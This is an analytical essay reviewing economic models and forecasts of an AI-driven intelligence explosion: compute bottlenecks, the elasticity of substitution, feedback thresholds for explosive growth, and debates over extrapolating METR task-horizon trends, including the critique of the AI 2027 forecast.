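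### If σ is exactly 1

The intermediate case, σ = 1, is a common default, and it is much less favourable to an explosion than its position in the table suggests. The weight γ then equals computing power's share of research spending, which Ho and Whitfill put at about two thirds for OpenAI. If only labour grows, about a third of the returns remain.

The company-based estimate of r falls from 0.96 to 0.32. The estimates based on paper counts also fall below 1. The highest of these, for language models, falls from about 1.9 to 0.6, and the upper end of its 90 percent interval falls from 3.2 to just under 1.1.

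Equivalently, the threshold for r rises from 1 to 3. It would be 2.4 if computing's share were 59 percent and 4 if it were 75 percent, the low and high ends of Ho and Whitfill's range. Anthropic's costs give a rough check. Epoch AI puts them at $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion for research and training computing and $2.7 billion for serving customers. Even if the remaining $2.9 billion all went to research staff, computing's share would be 59 percent, though these figures may leave out stock-based pay.

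Forethought halved its estimates of r to allow for fixed hardware, which corresponds to a computing share of one half. With a share of two thirds, the resulting range of 0.5 to 2 would have been about 0.3 to 1.3, mostly below the threshold.

### How high is the ceiling?

If σ is below 1, research input has a ceiling, but the ceiling may be too high to matter for a long time. For example, at σ = 0.99 with equal weights, unlimited labour could multiply research input by 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29.

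With equal weights, the ceiling is 0.5^(1/ρ) times the starting level. The table also shows the effect of large but finite increases in labour. A thousandfold increase is plausible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that one leading company's current computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands.

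| ρ | σ | Research input with 1,000 times the labour | With 100,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

The ceilings come from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where Davidson treats them as maximum speeds of software progress. But in the research equation, speed is F^λ, so at λ = 0.6, ceilings of 4, 32 and 1,024 on research input become maximum speed-ups of about 2.3, 8 and 64.

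The assumption of equal weights matters even more. If K and L both start at 1, γ is computing's present share of research spending. If that share is two thirds instead of one half, the ceilings on research input fall to 2.3, 7.6 and 58, before any adjustment for λ.

A high ceiling allows a large speed-up but does not ensure that progress keeps accelerating. Labour's share is the percentage by which research input rises when labour rises by 1 percent, and progress accelerates only while r times this share is above 1. With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, the share starts at one half, so r must be above 2 for progress to accelerate at all. After a thousandfold increase in labour, the share has fallen to about one fifth, so r must be above about 5 for progress to still be accelerating.

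If σ is below 1 and β is positive, growth can't keep accelerating forever, but a big temporary jump is still possible. Suppose automation makes software progress 8 times as fast overnight, the limit for ρ = −0.2 and λ = 0.6, and research input then stays at its ceiling. With β = 0.5, growth slows to its original percentage rate once software has become 64 times as efficient. If software efficiency was tripling every year before automation, that improvement takes about 19 months, compared with almost four years at the old pace.

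### The argument over bottlenecks

Researchers at Epoch AI have used evidence from manufacturing to argue that computing power is likely to be a bottleneck. They cited a 2014 estimate by Oberfield and Raval that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American factories is 0.7. If AI research were similar, they wrote, a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. With equal weights on labour and computing power, an elasticity of 0.7 limits research input to about five times its starting level if computing power stays fixed.

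Davidson accepts that this is one of the strongest objections to a software explosion, but he thinks the factory figure is a poor guide. Such estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also tend to measure short-run effects. Long-run estimates of σ are closer to 1, because firms have time to find methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

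This is a good reason to distrust 0.7, but it supports an explosion less than it seems to. We also lack evidence at extreme ratios for a σ close to 1. Even if σ is exactly 1, an explosion still requires r to be above 2 or 3, depending on computing's share of spending. Davidson says that without a hard bottleneck the returns look comfortably large enough, but that depends on the upward adjustments to r for new capabilities, since most of the measured values would fall short.

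Davidson also finds an implied maximum speed below 10 times today's pace implausible, and he doubts any maximum below 30 times, because researchers with unlimited help could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and optimise every part of the software. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. These are informed guesses about a situation nobody has seen, and Davidson says that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed.

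Davidson's best argument is that researchers need experiments, and computing power is only a means of running them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs, research labor and experiments, then grow with software efficiency (A), and the case for a fixed bottleneck disappears.

In the constant-elasticity function, the value of r needed for an explosion depends on how fast the number of useful experiments grows with A. Suppose that each doubling of A doubles AI labour and multiplies the number of useful experiments by 2^θ, with θ between 0 and 1. At θ = 1 both inputs double, so F doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for an explosion is again r > 1. At θ = 0 the number of experiments is fixed, as in Whitfill and Wu's model. For values of θ between these, if σ is below 1, experiments become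 the scarce input and F eventually grows as A^θ, so an explosion requires θr > 1. If the number of useful experiments grows at half the rate of AI labour (θ = 1/2), r has to be above 2.

A sceptic might argue that θ is close to 0 because the useful experiments are those close in scale to the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu note that better software makes small experiments and the largest training run more powerful by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. Davidson also points out that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible, yet software kept improving. If those experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed.

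The historical reply is a real problem for the view that σ is close to zero and only frontier experiments count, but it is less convincing as evidence about a world with fixed hardware. Davidson himself lowered his estimate of r because some past improvements may have worked only with bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who found that software for the main training stage improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. They illustrate how progress could stall with an extreme model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of the algorithms and T is training computing power. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until companies buy more chips.

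Even here, it isn't certain which way the causation runs. Companies may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they were planning to scale up, and with fixed hardware they might look for different ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on computing bottlenecks mixed. It accepts that an explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but notes that researchers can already predict some things about large models from very small ones.

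Davidson's last argument is that progress needs only one route that avoids the bottleneck, which might be better experimental design, better tools built around existing models, or AI-generated training data. He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0 and says that values in this range give similar results in the early stages. In the table above, however, a thousandfold increase in labour gives 10 times the research input when ρ is −0.2 and 32 times when it is 0. Overall, he estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

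### What the 2026 work adds

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, σ describes substitution between research tasks, some of which still need humans. The paper's simulations draw σ from between 0 and 0.83, always below 1, yet 49 percent of them produce an explosion. Uncertainty about σ accounts for only 2 percent of the variance in the outcome. As AI improves, the share of tasks that need humans shrinks, and if it shrinks fast enough, the shortage of human labor stops holding research back. The paper explicitly leaves out limits on computing power for experiments, so its results, including the small effect of σ, would carry over to those limits only if AI also reduced the need for experiments fast enough, which is close to what Davidson expects.

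Experiments and AI researchers also compete for the same chips. According to OpenAI figures quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the share of the company's research computing that runs AI coding systems grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The company evidently judged that the extra AI labour was worth the computing power. But without knowing the starting share, we cannot tell how many experiments were displaced.

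Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research input currently rises with AI capability, which lets them avoid estimating σ. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Assuming r = 1, they find that acceleration sustains itself only if each additional point on the index raises research input by at least 15 percent. Anthropic staff reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. Over the 16 points gained since early 2025, that is a compounded increase of 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high.

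Even the 9 percent gain is in staff productivity, and staff are only one input to research. If labour's share is a third, research input rises by about 3 percent per point. However, the 15 percent threshold would fall to about 8 percent if r were 2, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising as AI improves. Their calculation suggests progress was not yet self-sustaining over that period, but it can't show whether computing power will become a tighter limit as AI labour grows.

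## Does automation make economic growth explode?

A software intelligence explosion takes place on a fixed stock of chips. In the wider economy, growth provides money for more chips, and AI can help design them. This loosens the limit on computing power, but the forecast then depends on all the other work an economy has to do. Three inputs can change the kind of growth that results: how easily one task can replace another (σ again, but between tasks), whether machines end up doing every task or people still do a few, and how strongly research in one industry speeds up research in the others.

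### Growth while people still do some of the work

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out a standard model in which production requires a fixed list of tasks that machines gradually take over from people. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) summarises the result. Growth can explode if AI takes over every task in producing both goods and ideas, but bottlenecks may limit growth until then.

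The bottlenecks arise if σ is below 1, because the scarcest tasks then limit output, just as scarce experiments can limit AI research. Jones and Tonetti call these tasks "weak links". For example, a hospital with free and instant diagnosis still can't treat more patients than its nurses can look after.

Weak links don't stop growth, because workers move into the tasks machines haven't taken over, and each of those tasks gets more labour. If machines take over 2 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, people still do about 36 percent of the original tasks after 50 years and 13 percent after a century. In Jones and Tonetti's version of the model, output per worker grows at x/(1 − σ), where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, provided capital's share of income is stable and people get no better at their own tasks. With x at 2 percent and σ at 0.3,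 that is 2.9 percent a year. Growth stays exponential even though machines end up doing nearly everything. It explodes only if x rises or machines take over the last task.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) used a simpler model and looked for signs of an explosion in American data. His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", and the productivity of information capital rises at a constant rate. If σ between the two is below 1, capital's share of income and growth per person both fall towards zero. If σ is exactly 1, growth is steady. If σ is above 1, capital's share approaches 100 percent, and output comes almost entirely from information capital, which produces more of itself at an ever faster rate. In his simulation, with σ at 1.25 and productivity rising 10 percent a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70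 years.

In Nordhaus's equations, output grows superexponentially but stays finite at every date. He still calls this a singularity, and for practical purposes he puts it at the point where growth passes 20 percent a year.

| Test | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Is σ between labour and capital above 1? | It is near 1, and the data can't reliably separate it from 1 |
| Is productivity growth rising? | No; it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14 |
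| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 |
| Is capital rising ever faster relative to output? | No; the ratio has drifted down since 1960 |
| Is information capital a growing part of all capital? | Yes, although the share of computers themselves fell recently |
| Do measurement errors hide an acceleration? | No broad sign of one in other industries up to 2014 |

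He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the industries with the fastest-falling prices. On the whole, they were shifting slightly away from those industries, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percent a year. In his model, demand alone could not produce a singularity.

Two tests were positive, and Nordhaus extrapolated the trends behind both. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent once capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent, which would happen around 2100 if the trend since 2000 continued. Information capital would take more than a century to become similarly dominant.

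Later data barely change these results. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share in American private business at 33 percent in 2000 and 42 percent in 2023, a rise of about 0.4 points a year. If that trend continued, the share would reach 80 percent around 2120. The share of income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computing power became far more plentiful, which suggests a σ below 1 for computers. Jones and Tonetti still describe past growth as stable. Their accounts end in 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI, and the tests of the capital-output ratio and of measurement error need to be rerun.

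A deeper problem with the capital-share test is that a rising share doesn't show whether σ is above or below 1. Nordhaus's model predicts a rising share when σ is above 1, but the share also rises when σ is below 1 and machines keep taking over tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, capital's share would have fallen almost to zero by 2023. The straight-line projections are also of little use for predicting dates, because they assume no acceleration, which is what the test is meant to detect. They do show how little had happened by the time the data ended.

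### When research sectors speed each other up

In Nordhaus's model, information capital improves at the same rate whatever AI can do. In *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) let AI affect its own rate of improvement through research on software, chip quality and technology in general. Improvements in general technology raise output, and higher output pays for more chips.

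One can derive their condition by following a small increase around the loop. Effective AI labour is chip spending times chip quality times software efficiency. Chip spending is a fixed share of output, so the growth rate of AI labour is the sum of the growth rates of output, chip quality and software efficiency.

Now raise AI labour by 1 percent, and let f be the share of tasks in each sector that AI does.

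- Research input for software rises by f_S percent, so software improves by f_S r_S percent, where r_S is the returns to software research.
- Chip quality improves by f_H r_H percent in the same way.
- Output rises by f_Y percent from AI's work in production, once other capital has caught up.
- General technology improves by f_A r_A percent. This raises output by f_A r_A/α percent, where α is labour's share of income, because the extra output also pays for extra capital.

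If the four effects add up to more than 1 percent, each trip around the loop produces more AI labour than the trip before. Growth explodes when

f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/α > 1

For software, Davidson and colleagues take r to be about 1, within a range of 0.83 to 1.3. For chips they use 5 and for general technology 0.32, both from earlier work on how quickly ideas become harder to find. With α at 0.6, the condition becomes

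f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A > 1

Suppose AI does 10 percent of the tasks in every sector. The left side is 0.75. An extra 1 percent of AI labour leads to a further 0.75 percent, then 0.57 percent, and so on, for a total of about 4 percent. The economy grows faster than before but settles at a steady rate. At 15 percent automation the left side is 1.13, every round is larger than the last, and output in the model reaches infinity at a finite date. The threshold is about 13 percent. Davidson and colleagues calculate that 8 percent automation would already double the long-run growth rate.

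Most of this comes from chips. The last column below repeats the calculation with returns of 1 for chip research instead of 5.

| Sectors where AI does an equal share of tasks | Share needed | Share needed if r for chips were 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | About 100% | About 100% |
| Chip research | 20% | 100% |
| Software research and production | 50% | 50% |
| Software and chip research | 17% | 50% |
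| Software and chip research, and production | 14% | 33% |
| All three kinds of research, and production | 13% | 28% |

The estimate of 5 reflects half a century of Moore's law, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that transistors may be close to their physical limits. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, from Forethought, where Davidson works, gives only about a 65 percent chance that better chip technology could sustain accelerating progress by itself. There would be little doubt if returns were sure to stay at five times the threshold.

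Returns to software research (r_S), by contrast, matter much less once AI also automates other sectors. If automation is equal across all sectors, raising r_S from 0.83 to 1.3 shifts the threshold by less than one percentage point. If AI automates only software research, it would have to do 77 percent of that research when r_S is 1.3, and even complete automation would not be enough when r_S is 0.83.

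A later version of the paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), simulates an economy where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks elsewhere. The simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. In the January condition, the 5 percent contributes 0.33, so r_S would only have to exceed 0.67. The chess estimate of 0.83 and the company-based estimate of 0.96 are both above 0.67 but below 1. Software returns slightly below 1 therefore don't rule out an explosion, because the threshold of 1 applies only when nothing else in the economy responds.

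Automating general research has a smaller effect. If AI did all general research and nothing else, the left side would be 0.53, and AI would also have to do about 47 percent of production to reach the threshold. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the wider literature, similarly conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not.

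### The 13 percent threshold needs σ to be exactly 1

Davidson and colleagues call their 13 percent threshold "strikingly low" and attribute this to the January model setting σ between tasks at 1, which lets rapid progress in a few tasks speed up growth across the whole economy. The threshold is a knife-edge in the economists' strict sense, because it exists only at σ = 1. If σ is below 1, no fixed share of automated tasks short of 100 percent is enough for an explosion, while if it is above 1, any positive share is eventually enough under their calibration, because AI labour keeps growing faster than the human workforce and comes to dominate production.

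How far σ is below 1 also matters. Suppose AI makes 13 percent of equally important tasks free and unlimited, and the displaced workers move to the other 87 percent. Effective labour then rises by at most 22 percent if σ is 0.3, but fourfold if σ is 0.9 and about a millionfold if σ is 0.99. The January model could be a good guide for a long time if σ is that close to 1, but it is no guide to partial automation at all if σ is 0.3.

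In the later version, bottlenecks don't overturn the result if tasks are automated fast enough. That is a reasonable answer, but it means the share of tasks AI can do at a given moment matters less to a forecast than how quickly AI becomes able to do the rest, and whether it can eventually do all of them.

Epoch AI's GATE (2025) simulates AI and the economy in much more detail but has the same basic structure, with AI replacing human labour in both production and research. The inputs to check for a change in the kind of growth are therefore σ between tasks, whether AI can do every task, and the returns to research. Davidson and colleagues say GATE's detail makes it impossible to isolate the separate feedback loops, so it doesn't give a threshold directly, as their four-term sum does.

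### Weak links and the case for slow growth

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. They cite estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, most of which lie between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates are upper limits on σ because firms can also respond to price changes by automating whole tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

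At such values, even extreme automation has modest effects. Suppose AI did half of all paid human work, worth a third of the economy, with infinite productivity. Jones and Tonetti calculate that output would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3, rise by half at σ = 0.5, and more than triple at σ = 0.75. This calculation assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48 percent, more than twice the published figure but still far from an explosion.

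Jones and Tonetti consider three long-run outcomes. If people must always do some share of the tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. If machines can do every task by some finite date, growth explodes. In the intermediate case, people always keep some work, but their share of tasks shrinks towards zero. Growth then explodes if Φ, Jones and Tonetti's measure of how strongly growth feeds back into research and automation, is above 1.

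They estimate Φ twice. If AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950, Φ is 0.95. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, Φ is 2.06. A simplified version of their formula shows where the numbers come from:

Φ ≈ (productivity growth in human tasks + x/(1 − σ)) / (growth of output)

For private business, x is 1.7 percent and output grows by 3 percent a year, so Φ is about (0.5 + 2.4)/3, or 0.98. For computers, x is 4 percent and Φ is about 2.1.

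The private-business result is as close to its threshold as any in this literature. With the other inputs fixed, the simplified Φ reaches 1 when σ is 0.32 instead of 0.3, or when x is 1.75 percent instead of 1.7. Φ is 1.3 at σ = 0.5, which is within the range of the cited estimates, and 0.8 at σ = 0.1. The model therefore has a threshold near σ = 0.3, well below the usual one at 1.

Crossing the threshold changes little for a long time. At Φ = 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, but it reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above the old trend. Even the paths with complete and incomplete automation are indistinguishable for 75 years. Under the computer-industry calibration, however, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks.

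That second calibration also shows a weakness in Nordhaus's tests. In the intermediate case, capital's share stays near 37 percent while growth explodes, because the few tasks left to people become very valuable. Someone watching for capital's share to approach 80 percent would therefore get no warning of the explosion.

### Estimating the thresholds from past automation

Economists have more data on σ than on the other two inputs. Most of the evidence puts it below 1, and the falling income share of computers is consistent with this. Nordhaus reads the literature as showing that the elasticity between capital and labour is close to 1. This conflicts less with the other evidence if that elasticity is only an upper limit on σ between tasks. A σ below 1 is therefore a reasonable working assumption. But the data don't show whether it is 0.2 or 0.5, and that difference is enough to put Φ on either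 side of its threshold. The data also don't cover an economy in which most tasks cost almost nothing.

The estimate of the automation rate x is less reliable. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how much of each task machines did in different years. They call the measurement "heroic", which is fair. If the true rate were half the tool's estimate, the simplified Φ for private business would fall from 0.98 to about 0.57, and the minimum gap between the yearly improvement of machines and that of people would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. A different list of tasks could presumably move x by more than the 0.05 points between it and the threshold.

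We also can't use their task shares to judge how close the economy is to the 13 percent in Davidson and colleagues' model. By the ChatGPT measure, machines of all kinds did 81 percent of private-business tasks in 2023, but the 13 percent refers only to AI's share of the work that human labour would otherwise do. To apply the condition, one would have to measure that share separately in software research, chip research and production, weighting each task by its cost.

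Past data provide little evidence about whether automation will be complete. Jones and Tonetti fit all three endings to the same history, and the endings diverge only later. The argument therefore has to be about particular tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that for several decades people will continue to look after dementia patients at night, rewire old buildings and run kindergartens. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), responding to a version of the model with σ at 0.2, predicts that machines will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The post expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones.

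The post is right that σ, the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks, stops mattering once people are no longer the bottleneck. Other scarce inputs, such as energy, would then limit growth. The post's date for general-purpose robots is much less certain because it assumes that the rapid gains on software tasks will carry over to physical work. Still, Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario assumes the opposite, that AI will take over tasks at roughly the rate earlier machines did, and seventy years of data on tractors, typewriters and computers can't confirm that either.

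## Do AI timelines depend on task horizons growing faster than exponentially?

METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, track AI progress more directly than the task shares that Jones and Tonetti got from ChatGPT. AI systems fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to their success rates and finds the task length at which the curve passes 50 percent. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

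Task horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but perhaps not at a steady rate. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, AI could manage very long tasks years earlier than if the doubling time stabilizes.

### From a trend to a date

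A simple forecast needs the current horizon, the doubling time, and the horizon at which AI could do the job in question:

time needed = doubling time × log2(required horizon / current horizon)

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a version of this method for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario, to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This means roughly an AI that matches a leading company's best programmers and works 30 times as fast. Two forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a horizon of 1.5 months would be enough, while Lifland required 10 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, those horizons are 250 and 20,000 hours, which are about 10 and 16 doublings from 15 minutes. If the doubling time stayed constant, reaching them would take about 45 and 73 months.

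Each forecaster gave steady doubling a probability of roughly 40 percent. They gave about the same probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, infinitely many doublings take

T + T(1 − α) + T(1 − α)² + … = T/α

If the first doubling of the horizon takes time T and each later doubling takes a fraction α less time than the one before, the first n doublings take T[1 − (1 − α)^n]/α. With T at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. In the growth law dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the horizon, an α of 0.1 corresponds to an exponent p of about 1.15, and an α of 0 corresponds to p = 1.

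| α | Months to 250 hours | Months to 20,000 hours | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (doublings get longer) | 56 | 109 | Never |
| 0 | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 0.05 | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.15 | 24 | 28 | 30 |

*AI 2027* gave earlier dates than these because it also assumed that AI would speed up its own development, even on the "exponential" curve.

The last column has a threshold at α = 0, because the horizon never becomes infinite if α is zero or negative. The other two columns are very sensitive to α but have no threshold, because a horizon that keeps doubling eventually passes any finite length. The forecast therefore depends on a threshold only if replacing programmers requires an infinite horizon. In that case, a small error in α around zero determines whether the forecast gives a date at all. If a finite horizon is enough, the same error moves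 the date by months or a few years.

A large α also makes disagreement about the requirement matter less. Lifland's figure was 80 times Jurkovic's, which adds 28 months at α = 0 but fewer than 8 at α = 0.1.

### The argument over *AI 2027*

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, published a long critique of the forecast in 2025. One complaint was that the forecasters had set α at exactly 10 percent, with no uncertainty and little explanation, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model. They had given T an 80 percent interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Even with α fixed, that interval puts the infinite horizon anywhere from 25 to 90 months away.

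titotal also described a test by a Reddit user, who changed the starting horizon in the *AI 2027* code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for superhuman coders was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035. The formula shows why the peak hardly moved. On the accelerating curve, an AI starting at 15 nanoseconds needs 36 extra doublings to reach 250 hours, but it gets there only 15 months later than an AI starting at 15 minutes.

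This is a fault in the code, though it does less damage to the idea behind it. If doublings get easier as tasks get longer, they should be much harder for an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon than for today's AI. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, working backwards from today gives about 16 years for that AI's first doubling. The Reddit user left T at 4.5 months, as the code allowed, which broke the link between the horizon and the difficulty of the next doubling. A defender could fairly say that the observed doubling time already reflects how far along the curve we are, in which case the date depends entirely on T and α. The forecasters had a rough measurement of T and a guess for α.

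titotal's most telling objection concerns the shape of the curve. METR's data at the time had 11 points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers and each superexponential, and could see almost no difference in how well they fitted. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030. The other predicted a horizon of a few months in the same year. A wider set of six curves, each with some story to justify it, gave superhuman coders in under a year, in ten years, or never. titotal endorsed none of them.

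*AI 2027* gave two main arguments for acceleration. One was that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks, because there are fewer new skills to learn. Each step is between five and six doublings, and six successive 10 percent reductions nearly halve the doubling time, so this guess matches α = 0.1. But the guess is about people, and titotal doubted that it carries over to AI, which learns from examples, because there are far more examples of short tasks than of year-long ones.

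The other argument was that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so its horizon must at some point become infinite. But as the authors acknowledged, METR scores AI on its absolute success rate, not on whether it beats a person, so an AI could be better than everyone at every length and still have a finite horizon if it fails more often as tasks get longer. Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, it doesn't follow that the acceleration has begun, or that each doubling will shrink by the same fraction. Horizons could double steadily for years and then jump when somebody finds a better training method.

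Lifland replied for himself and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. He acknowledged several mistakes, paid titotal $500 for finding them, and maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were "a serious possibility". He defended the model's complexity by arguing that forecasters should make their best guess about every factor that matters. He first wrote that the critique wouldn't change their median much, then amended this to say it might. A revised version of the model used a range of values for α and moved Lifland's dates back by about two years.

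### Could the measurements settle it?

The exponential and faster-than-exponential curves are hard to tell apart early on, when telling them apart matters most. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months (T), the task horizon grows by a factor of 6.3 in a year on a steady trend, and by 7.7 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (α = 0.1). After two years the factors are about 40 and 150.

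A gap of 20 percent after one year is far smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's estimated task horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower end, so even the two-year gap would fit within the interval. The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 could do most of METR's tasks, leaving few long ones to test it on. Growth since GPT-5, about six months earlier, gives a doubling time of 2.5 months on the central estimate, 5 months at the lower end and little more than 1 month at the upper end.

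People have still drawn conclusions from single models. When GPT-5's 80% horizon came out at 25 minutes, a commenter in tdo's thread called it strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose published graph showed 4 hours by the end of 2025. The result was evidence against that graph but not much evidence about α, because the trend has too much scatter for one slow release to reveal much about it. Cotra's forecast, by contrast, soon looked too low. In January 2026 she guessed that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and Opus 4.6 was halfway there within weeks.

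Longer-run estimates of the doubling time are more robust. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The trend could still be biased if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, because it would then have understated how long those tasks take an ordinary programmer. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

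METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and estimates the relation from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises at a roughly constant rate per doubling elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is slight evidence against the *AI 2027* argument that doublings get easier as tasks get longer, because the easy stretch is at the short end and doublings beyond it show no clear sign of getting easier. The estimate doesn't extend to tasks that take a year, where *AI 2027* predicts the biggest change.

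METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The rest of its title says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued exponential improvement on some capabilities, compared with an earlier trend of doubling every four months. Results were much weaker where success depends on judgement. For example, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

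A horizon on tasks with automatic scoring may also be the wrong thing to extrapolate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from METR's benchmark with figures from research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so a constant gap of that size would delay a forecast by about 20 months if horizons double every four months. Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026, which would mean that horizons on real work also double more slowly. Four months is a short period for judging whether growth is slow or fast.

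### The Automated Coder moves to the 2030s and back

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* model with the AI Futures Model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes. The new model's main milestone for timelines is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep over all its human software engineers. The forecasters choose the time horizon they think an Automated Coder needs, then use METR's trend to convert it into an amount of effective compute. The model simulates when a company will reach that amount, given its chips, its staff and the help it gets from AI. Because the model relates horizons to effective compute rather than calendar time, a slowdown in chip purchases delays the Automated Coder whether horizon growth is exponential or faster.

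Changing α moved the forecast less than revising the model did. With median settings, the old horizon model gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential, a difference of 20 months. The new model gave December 2031, about five years later than the old superexponential forecast. The authors attribute about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI helping with research, and about one each to updated parameters, slower growth in computing power and staff, and a separate allowance for experiments. Part of the two-year change came from correcting an error, since the old model had in effect left out that software improvements get harder to find.

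α had not stopped mattering. With Kokotajlo's settings the new model gave an Automated Coder in 2029. When he switched to purely exponential horizons and kept his other settings, the date moved to 2034. A reader who changed only this setting on the model's public website got 2042, presumably because the other inputs there differed from Kokotajlo's. One disputed number, in other words, could move the forecast from one decade into the next.

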